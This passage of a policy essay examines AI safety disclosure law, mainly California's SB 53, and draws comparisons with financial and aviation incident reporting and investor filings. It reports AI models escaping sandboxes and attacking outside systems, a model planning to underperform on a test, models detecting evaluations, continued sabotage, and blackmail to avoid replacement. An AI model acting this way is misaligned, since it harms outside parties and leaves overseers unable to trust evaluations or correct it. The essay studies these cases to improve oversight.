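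Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports under SB 53 as a "continuous feedback loop". The loop can change what developers do only if someone acts on the documents, and SB 53 gives the state no power to reject a weak framework or stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state also has no systematic way to check compliance, and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law has companies state what they intend to do, but managing catastrophic risk requires proof that they did it.

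More sympathetic observers also treat the law as a beginning. In his October report for AEI, John Bailey credits it and its successors with holding developers to their safety commitments. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues called SB 53 "a critical first step" in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also say that how well the law works will depend on basic choices, such as which companies it should cover and how detailed a framework must be.

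The report is mainly a guide to implementing the law, and several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in that law. One writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

On 18 November, Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, published recommendations that go much further. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards, and developers would need independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, order the shutdown of a dangerous model. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom had recently signed two related laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and the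 other a public registry of AI auditors.

These steps are evidence against the sceptics' fear that a disclosure law makes legislators think they have done enough. They only weakly support the opposite claim, that SB 53 supplied the evidence for better rules. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the best-known incidents themselves, probably without SB 53 requiring it.

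### Why one year cannot show cause

A developer can publish a framework and not follow it, or follow one that demands too little to make its models safer. Anyone can check whether a framework has been published, but checking whether the developer followed it usually requires access to the company. Measuring the effect on catastrophic risk is harder still. Mining injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 13% fall. Los Angeles alone had more than 200 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, but Ho and colleagues found that food-related admissions varied too much for their planned trial to reliably detect a 20% improvement. The catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent are much rarer, so a year with none would be likely even without the law.

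Even a clear change in behaviour would be hard to attribute to SB 53. In 2026 the European Union began to enforce its own rules, models became much more capable, and the July break-ins alarmed the public. Any of these might have made developers more careful. Some developers may also have changed their practices in 2025 in anticipation of the law. The salmonella outbreak led good researchers to the wrong conclusion even though they had data on thousands of restaurants and a comparison group. SB 53's heavier duties apply to only a handful of companies, and there is no similar group of large American developers outside the law to compare them with.

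The spread of similar laws will not make it much easier to measure whether disclosure changes what developers do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks in several states, including New York, Illinois and Michigan. In Los Angeles County, researchers could compare cities that adopted the restaurant grading rule at different times because each city had its own restaurants. But the state AI laws apply to the same few developers, which already have to comply in California.

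The law could also be working without any visible change. Anthropic wanted it partly to stop companies from withdrawing disclosures. Suppose five developers published frameworks in 2025 and the same five did so in 2026. A before-and-after comparison would show no effect, even if two of them would have stopped without the law.

Researchers could learn more by comparing how the same company reports on different topics. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk but not energy use, for example. If reporting on catastrophic risk improved after January 2026 while reporting on energy use did not, the law would be a more plausible cause than a general move towards openness. The July break-ins would still complicate the comparison, because they gave developers a separate reason to say more about catastrophic risk.

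## Do required incident reports inform regulators or flood them?

Government officials have to decide whether to investigate each incident report they receive. If the law requires too few reports, officials won't learn of some serious incidents, but if it requires too many, they may get to the serious ones late because they are reviewing trivial ones. AI regulators have barely begun to face this choice, but financial regulators have faced it since the 1990s.

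### How fines can make reports worthless

American banks must send a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they think a customer may be laundering money. The government can fine a bank for missing a crime, but not for reporting an innocent customer. One false report named Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed how such one-sided fines can backfire. In his model, a bank checks each transfer and decides whether to report it, and the government decides how hard to investigate. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, and nobody can later reconstruct how suspicious a transfer looked at the time. The government learns only whether the bank filed a report.

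Suppose 1 transfer in 100 is money laundering and the bank's check gives the right answer 90% of the time. Among transfers that fail the check, 1 in 12 is laundering. Among those that pass, it is 1 in 892. If the bank reports only the failures, investigators know where to look. But the bank will also report a transfer that passed if

chance that it is laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine > cost of a report.

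If the government discovers 10% of unreported laundering and a report costs $100, a fine of $892,000 makes the expected penalty for not reporting a transfer that looks clean equal to the cost of reporting it. Above that fine, the bank reports every transfer, so a reported transfer has a 1 in 100 chance of being laundering, the same as if the bank had never checked it. The fine can also be too low. If each check costs $1, the bank stops checking when the fine falls below about $13,000.

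Takáts therefore suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, since every extra report makes the others less useful. He also concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder and a bank that doesn't report will already run a greater risk.

In an earlier draft, Takáts (2006) compared the model with American data. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed fairly level. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not anything looked suspicious. This evidence fits the model, but prosecutors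 may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

The European evidence is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports became more numerous and less informative in most countries, but fewer and better in the Netherlands. It attributes the difference partly to legal culture. Two studies of Italy also disagree. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concluded from data for 2009 to 2012 that Italian bankers probably over-report. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013 and found that they filed about 18% more reports after an inspection. High-quality reports increased too, so stricter enforcement can produce useful reports as well as noise. The effect came mainly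 from inspections that led to a disciplinary step, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand.

### An archive or an alarm

American financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day. Investigators cope by searching them, and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 63.9 million searches of these and related filings. IRS criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened started from a filing. The reports seem to be more useful for supporting existing investigations than for prompting new ones.

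Even an archive of reports can hold far more than anyone needs. Banks must report large cash transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that police and other agencies had opened only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in FinCEN's portal from 2014 to 2023. In April 2026 the Treasury proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in a FinCEN statement that Washington had asked banks to measure success by "the volume of paperwork".

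An AI regulator that already knows which model to look up could use an archive of incident reports, for example to check whether that model had misbehaved before. But if a model is starting to escape its developer's control, the regulator needs someone to notice the first report about it.

### Forty reports or four hundred

Suppose AI developers have 1,000 unusual events in a year, of which 10 are serious, and a regulator can investigate 50. A narrow rule produces 40 reports, 8 of them about serious events. The regulator investigates all 40 and finds all 8. A broad rule produces 400 reports that include all 10 serious events. If the regulator picks 50 at random, it finds 10 × 50/400 = 1.25 of them on average. It would have to investigate 320 reports to find an average of 8.

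| Rule | Reports | Serious events reported | How the regulator chooses | Serious events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 | 8 | Investigates all | 8 |
| Broad | 400 | 10 | 50 at random | 1.25 on average |
| Broad | 400 | 10 | 50 after good sorting | 9 |

Sorting the reports first can reverse the result. In the last row, a quick first reading selects 9 of the 10 serious reports and, wrongly, 41 of the other 390, or about 10.5%. To match the narrow rule, the first reading has to catch 8 serious reports and let through no more than 42 others. If developers had to report all 1,000 events, those 42 would be 4.2% of the harmless ones, so the sorting would need to be much more accurate.

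The example treats all serious events as equally important, which may make the narrow rule look better than it is. The two events the rule misses are probably of a kind legislators did not foresee, and may be the ones a regulator most needs to hear about.

Regulators need information to sort reports well, and companies' own ratings are not enough. Italian banks grade the risk of each transaction they report. In the data that Gara and colleagues used, banks rated about 65% of their reports as high-risk, while the authority that received them gave a high rating to only half. California's form for AI incidents collects little information. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

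But California has far fewer companies to deal with. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. An official who is puzzled by a report can call the developer. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

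Aviation uses different systems for accidents and near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, has therefore collected the reports since 1976. Its staff remove identifying details, look for urgent hazards and send out warnings.

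Pilots also have a personal incentive to take part. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation. Airlines and other operators must still notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight.

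Under this arrangement, a large number of minor reports does little harm, because nobody has to investigate each one and accident reports go to a different agency. But voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens, since nobody knows how many pilots did not report it.

### Who decides what counts as an AI incident

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wants a similar division for AI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), it argues that the law should require reports only of precisely defined events. It says a broad definition would bury urgent reports, and a vague one would lead companies to report different things. Under its proposal, near misses and early warnings would go through voluntary channels. The Forum argues that sharing information there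 should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would share less if it did.

The Forum already runs such a channel. Its members agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples.

The aviation comparison supports having two channels more than it supports the Forum's channel in particular. NASA is a public body outside the airline industry, and it publishes what it learns. The Forum has so far tested its channel only among member companies and is still exploring how to share information with governments. A pilot can also report without the airline's permission and gets protection in return, whereas in the Forum's scheme the company decides whether an event is serious enough to report and whether to share it.

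The summer's break-ins showed how much a narrow definition can miss. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been injured, and that the law doesn't cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

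Voluntary disclosure only partly filled the gap. OpenAI published an account and let in outside investigators, who agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. A duty to report near misses might have alerted the state weeks before the attack became public, if someone there had recognised what the report meant. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed.

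A definition of a reportable incident can be precise without being narrow. In August OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI proposed this as a monitoring rule, but the same description could define a reportable incident, which would cover the Hugging Face attack and leave out thousands of harmless errors. Monitoring costs money, however, and Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

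A wider definition would also have to specify what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 AI agents and more than 17,000 automated actions, but a regulator would want one report about it. If companies' monitoring software filed a report for every suspicious action, it could produce the flood the Forum fears.

In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the definition, asking experts how to add loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). Their November recommendations would require reports of more kinds of incident and cut California's usual deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

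A shorter deadline would probably increase the number of reports. A developer can often find out within 15 days whether an event qualifies, but if it has only two days, it may have to report events that it only suspects qualify. The Forum warns that hurried reports will be unreliable if they have to explain the cause. Requiring a brief first notice, then a full report once the developer has investigated, would largely meet that objection.

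### What California has received

No public record shows whether California has received any incident reports in 2026. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and the public to file confidentially but gives no figures. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The only publicly known filings are in Europe, where the commissioner responsible for the AI Act has said that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted incident reports.

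Takáts's model suggests that California should worry more about developers reporting too little than too much. As with banks, the law penalizes a large developer for failing to report but not for reporting too much. But a developer's report costs far more than an hour of clerical work, because it could lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. The law also lets officials share incident reports with other parts of the state government and with federal agencies, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The maximum fine is $1 million, so with a 10% chance of discovery, a developer that hides a reportable incident faces an average fine of at most $100,000. If it expects reporting to cost more than that, it has a financial reason to hide the incident, though being caught could also damage its reputation.

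The first annual summary, due from January 2027, should make this easier to judge. The most useful figures would be the number of reports under each part of the definition, how many came from developers and how many from the public, and how long developers took to file. The number of reports that turned out not to qualify would show whether developers are over-reporting. The Office may have to withhold some of these figures, because there are so few frontier developers that even a count could identify one.

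A total of zero reports would be hard to interpret on its own. It could mean that no incident met the definition or that developers did not report those that did, though the break-ins of 2026 rule out the possibility that nothing had gone wrong.

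## Where the comparison with company reporting to investors fails

Much of the evidence on whether people use disclosures comes from companies' reports to investors. It applies to AI only as far as the two kinds of reporting work alike. Anthropic, a leading developer that publishes system cards, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and now has to report to shareholders as well.

### How reporting to investors works

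After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed two laws that still govern American company reporting. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to file a document describing its business, finances and risks before selling new shares to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers companies whose shares already trade. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and was the first federal law to require audited financial statements, according to Binz and Graham's *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (2020).

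An investor reading one of these reports relies on many other people's work. Accountants calculate revenue and profit by rules that every company follows, so the investor can compare companies. An outside auditor checks the figures. Banks and research firms pay analysts to study the reports and advise clients. If the company lied, investors can sue it for what they lost.

What the analysts learn then reaches people who read nothing, because it changes the share price. Suppose a share trades at $100, and an analyst finds a footnote showing it is worth only $80. Her clients sell until the price falls to about $80. Someone who buys the next day without opening the report pays about $80 instead of $100. In practice the price can take months to adjust, as the slow reaction to Baxter's new warning showed.

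### Did the rules help investors?

The economist George Stigler doubted that SEC regulation had helped investors. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared large new issues of industrial shares from 1923 to 1928, before the SEC existed, with issues from 1949 to 1955. He measured each share against the whole market so that a general boom or slump would not distort the comparison. The table gives his averages for ordinary shares. A value of 80 means that a new share was worth 20% less than if it had moved with the market.

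| Years after issue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued 1923–28 | 81.9 | 65.1 | 56.2 | 52.8 | 58.5 |
| Issued 1949–55 | 81.6 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

In both periods, new shares lost nearly a fifth of their value relative to the market in their first year. The later issues did better after that, but Stigler gave this little weight, partly because a third of the earlier issues dated from 1928, just before the Great Depression. He concluded that the rules had "no important effect" on the quality of new shares. In 1973 George Benston of the University of Rochester reached a similar conclusion about companies' regular reports to the SEC, finding "no measurable positive effect" on shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange (quoted in Reason, 1974).

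The legal scholar Joel Seligman replies that Stigler's own figures support the opposite conclusion. The economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected errors in the data and found that the later issues did better in all five years. Stigler's recalculation found this in four of the five, though some of the differences were not statistically significant.

The performance of the later issues also varied much less. Stigler thought this was because fewer young companies were selling shares. Friend and Herman thought better disclosure had reduced surprises for investors and discouraged them from buying the riskiest issues. Both explanations fit the numbers, and it is hard to choose between them because a depression and a world war separated the two periods.

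Binz and Graham avoided this problem by comparing two groups of companies over the same six years around the 1934 Act. Before the Act, some companies left their sales out of their published accounts and others included them, so the Act changed more for the first group. In that group, the response of share prices to news about profits more than doubled, while in the other it stayed about the same. Investors seem to have found the new accounts more informative, but the Act also tightened accounting standards and enforcement, and the study cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of disclosure.

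In 1964 Congress extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded through dealers instead of on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that shares in the most affected companies earned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. So investors apparently thought the rules were worth more than they cost.

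The newer studies make better comparisons than Stigler's and suggest that mandatory disclosure did help investors. But all of this evidence comes from share prices, which are a poor guide to AI safety.

### What a share price leaves out

Anthropic publicly filed the registration statement for its listing, known as an S-1, on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But because a prospectus is about what could hurt the investment, Anthropic described even a disaster caused by another company's model as something that might lead to a backlash and new rules that "could adversely affect our business".

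Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* criticizes the company for mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and for playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. That may be fair, but the deeper problem is that shareholders can lose only what they invested, which a franker prospectus would not have changed.

Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. It has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would destroy the company and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected damage to others is $1 trillion, while the expected loss to shareholders is only $20 billion. If the developer spent $30 billion to halve the risk, it would reduce the expected damage to others by $500 billion. But it would reduce shareholders' expected loss by only $10 billion, leaving them $20 billion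 worse off, so a perfectly informed market would lower the share price.

The risk of extinction may affect the share price even less. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that someone at Anthropic had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price. Investors could have believed the warning and still bought, because cash would be as worthless as shares if everyone died.

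Anthropic shareholders who worry about safety can sell, but they cannot take over the company. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This could be good for safety, since ordinary shareholders might well vote for faster development.

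The best evidence against this pessimism comes from American mines, where injuries fell after owners had to include safety records in their reports to investors, even though the investors were not the people getting hurt. But mine accidents are common, and companies lose money on them through fines, stoppages and lost output, so investors can learn from experience how much a dangerous mine costs. They have no such experience for estimating the cost of an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

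The same problem limits how many people will be paid to look for danger. Analysts earn money because their clients can profit from what they find. Morningstar, a research firm, valued Anthropic at $92 a share, and Melius Research set a target of $155 within two years. In the example above, an analyst who discovered that the chance of catastrophe was 0.5% instead of 1% would change the value of a $111.50 share by less than 60 cents, so few clients would pay much for the discovery.

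### Scores without a common unit

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.29 billion. Most of the net loss came from a non-cash charge on notes that can convert into shares. Mowshowitz found similar charges in the accounts for the first half of the year frustrating, but he could identify them and set them aside because accounting rules require them to be listed separately. Later events also provide some check on accounts, since a company that invents sales will eventually have to explain why the money never arrived.

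A safety evaluation has neither advantage. When the UK testers reported that Mythos 5 continued sabotage 14% of the time, the figure depended on the scenario they wrote and the transcript they gave the model. Another laboratory with a different scenario might get 2% or 40%, and no later payment would show which figure was closer to the truth. Companies run many tests on their flagship models, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that only some let outside evaluators assess a model before release.

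Shared benchmarks would help for a while. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and programming. Leading developers already do so when they release a model. But the paper adds that the most capable models may be nearing the top of both scales, and readers cannot use a test that every new model passes to judge which one is more dangerous. Benchmarks therefore have to be replaced as models improve, whereas financial reports can keep using dollars as companies grow.

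Without an agreed measure, a lot depends on the developer's judgement. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate. Auditors also make judgement calls, but they apply a shared written standard.

### When the model recognises the test

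An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, whereas a company's warehouse holds the same stock whether or not an auditor is counting it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to cheat, but an AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

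An early example of a model suspecting a test comes from Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model was given a biology test with instructions implying that a high score would stop the company from releasing it. In its written reasoning, the model planned to get some answers wrong, then decided that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers. The result was good, but it is weak evidence of what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test. Models have since become better at recognizing tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

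Kovařík and colleagues use a simple calculation to show what this does to the evidence. A company has a programming model and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it would sometimes plant security flaws on purpose. It runs 1,000 tests. If a misaligned model planted a flaw in 1% of tasks, at random, its chance of passing every test would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

If misaligned models can't recognise the tests, a perfect result lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 50% to below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned model that recognises every test will behave well during testing and plant its flaws later. If all misaligned models could do this, the chance would still be 50% after a perfect result.

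An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose only one misaligned model in ten can recognise the tests. Nearly all the others fail, so the chance that a model with a perfect record is misaligned comes to about

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%.

The figure is 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 20,000, and running 10,000 tests would not change it, because the extra tests catch only models that would almost certainly have failed already. Publishing the extra results would make the system card longer without making its readers better informed.

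When a company deceives its auditors, a person has lied and a court can punish that person. But an AI developer could run its tests carefully, report the results truthfully and still mislead everyone, including itself, and penalties for false statements would not prevent this.

Developers can at least disclose how often a model seemed to notice that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues include this in their list of what companies should report. A high rate would be a reason to discount the model's good behaviour, but a low rate would be harder to interpret. The Claude example came to light because the model wrote down its suspicion, apparently without realising that anyone would read it. Kovařík and colleagues warn that later models may realise this and not write their suspicions down.

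### Models at work before their release

A listed American company reports its finances every quarter, whether or not it has launched a product. It must also announce certain major events, such as a merger agreement, within four business days. AI developers instead publish most of their safety reports when they launch products.

A company may have used a model for months before launching it. Anthropic said that its staff widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development, and that it made them four times as productive on average. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's programming tool, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex versions. Charnock and colleagues argue that a misaligned or hacked model with access to a company's research could distort safety work, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Anthropic warned investors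 that models which help build other models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use cover part of this period, and the EU's Code calls for a description of how a company has used a model in its own development work. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts about internal use a company must give. They propose questions about a model's abilities, uses and safeguards and the rules for staff, such as how long the model usually works without a person steering it and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

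These questions avoid some of the problems with evaluations, because hours and percentages mean much the same at every company. A developer might not volunteer the answers, partly because they could be embarrassing.

Tying reports to releases has other drawbacks. Companies rush to launch, so safety staff with other work to do will probably hurry to write any report that could delay a launch. Release-based reporting also encourages people to think that a model is harmless until customers can use it. A fixed schedule would reduce both problems, but it would cause delays too. Anthropic published system cards for new Mythos models in April, June and September 2026, so a report issued every 90 days could be one model behind. For benchmark scores, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

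Reporting on last quarter's model is good enough if the next one is only slightly more capable and the safeguards have some margin. It is much less useful if AI speeds up the research that produces the next model.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

Publishing a company's accounts may help its competitors but rarely endangers anyone, whereas publishing a detailed safety report can put people at risk. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. Publishing a full account before Anthropic had fixed them would have shown attackers where to start. Charnock and colleagues note that misaligned models could also use details about safeguards to get round them, which is plausible because models learn from published text.

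Some facts could also do harm because of how competitors would respond. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to its own research, competitors might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying some details, and giving the rest to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements.

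Since 2000 the SEC has barred listed companies from giving important information to analysts before everyone else, because whoever hears first can profit at other investors' expense. With AI safety, however, it is often better to tell a few people first, so that they can fix a problem before anyone exploits it.

Yet even securities law lets a company keep a draft filing confidential at first. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, and the public did not see the document until nearly five months later. A similar process could let an AI regulator question a developer about a draft system card before the public version appears, although most models would be superseded before a five-month review ended.

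### What carries over

Seligman defends disclosure to investors, not to the users or neighbours of AI companies, but several of his arguments do not depend on a share price. He contends that without a legal duty some companies will conceal or misrepresent important facts, that the public will have less confidence in the market, and that private bodies such as stock exchanges never secured enough disclosure on their own. The late and missing system cards of 2025 and 2026 suggest that his arguments about concealment and private bodies apply to AI developers too. On this view, the failures of the comparison are reasons to change what developers report and who checks it, not to exempt them from reporting.

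Liability for false statements is the easiest part of investor reporting to apply to safety disclosure, and Anthropic's stock market listing has already strengthened it for that company. Under SB 53 only the state can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its public offering, so if a false statement about safety in the prospectus caused the shares to fall 10% below the offer price, the buyers would lose about $8 billion and could sue for it themselves. They could also sue the banks that sold the shares, unless those banks had investigated properly. The banks can afford to check, since they are due to earn $550 million from the offering, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). No outsider has a comparable stake in the accuracy of a system card.

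This protects investors much better than it protects victims, who cannot sue over a prospectus they never relied on. It also encourages vague warnings. Anthropic told investors that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail" to stay in operation. It had been more specific in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported that the model turned to blackmail 84% of the time in a test where another model was about to replace it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another warning, that the company may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it. Such warnings make a lawsuit harder to win, because the company can say it told investors, but they do not help anyone judge how likely the harm is.

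A standard form would work best for facts that already have a clear meaning, such as which version of a model the company tested, when staff began using it, who outside the company examined it, and which planned tests the company did not run. Readers could compare the answers across developers without agreeing on how to measure danger.

The SEC's public archive may be the most useful part of investor reporting to copy. It keeps every filing with its date, so anyone can compare Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October with the amended version of 2 November. AI developers keep their documents on their own websites, where an altered file can replace the original, as Zhu found. The Transparency Index had to gather information about six companies by hand, and the whole edition took a year. A state office could require developers to file each framework and system card with it on the day they publish it, and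 could keep every version.

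## Can format and expert readers solve the overload problem?

An archive would keep every version of every document, but someone would still have to read them. Some researchers think legislators don't have to choose between more disclosure and less, because different people can get different documents. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, for example, proposed in 2024 that developers report different information to government, other companies and independent experts. Later proposals change either the form of a document or the people who read it. A remedy that helps someone who never opens a system card may not help an expert who has read it carefully and still can't tell whether a test was any good.

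### A standard form for test results

A system card might state that a model answered 60% of the questions on a biology test without saying how well human experts did, or how hard the company tried to get good answers out of the model. In August 2025 Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM to fill such gaps. It starts with chemical and biological tests, and its criteria fall into six groups:

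- the threat, including what ability the test measures and how that ability could lead to harm;
- the test itself, including the number of questions and how the company scored the answers;
- the model, including which version the company tested and what it did to draw out the model's best performance;
- the results, with a measure of their uncertainty;
- a comparison, usually with people who took the same test;
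- the company's interpretation of what the results say about risk.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts in developing STREAM, which includes a three-page template for reporting a test. A specialist who knows the template can go straight to the comparison with human experts and see at once whether the company left it blank. But the template would not make cards shorter, since a company that filled in three pages for each of twenty tests would publish sixty pages. STREAM makes evidence easier to find and weigh, but mostly for people who already understand such tests.

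A company can also fill in every box for a test too easy to reveal anything. If two companies use different tests, their completed forms won't show whose model is more dangerous. Vague answers are less of a worry than under California's training-data law, because details such as the number of questions on a test are hard to state vaguely.

### Results with and without safeguards

A model's score also depends on its safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its answers. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of dangerous questions with its safeguards off and 5% with them on. If the company published only the 5% figure, the model would look harmless, although anyone who got around the safeguards could get answers to close to 70% of the questions. Readers who saw only the 70% figure would overestimate what an ordinary customer could get from the model.

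*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research group FAR AI, found that leading companies rarely tested their models both before and after adding safety mitigations, did not use standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. It proposes requiring companies to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies and to meet a minimum standard for what they tell the public.

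Reporting scores from before and after safeguards are added gives people more to read, but the second score prevents a mistake that the first alone would cause. The "before" score can still be too low if the company does a poor job of removing the safeguards. For example, a model that has lost its filters but kept its training to refuse may decline questions it could have answered. Publishing the gap between the scores would also show thieves how much more they could do with a stolen model, so there is good reason to send some of the detail only to governments.

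### Summaries and lists of changes

A short summary on top of the full record is probably the most useful change for people who would otherwise read nothing. Short cards did well in the experiment by Bogucka and colleagues. But the developer usually writes the summary and decides what to include, which is how Anthropic's June summary came to omit the sabotage result.

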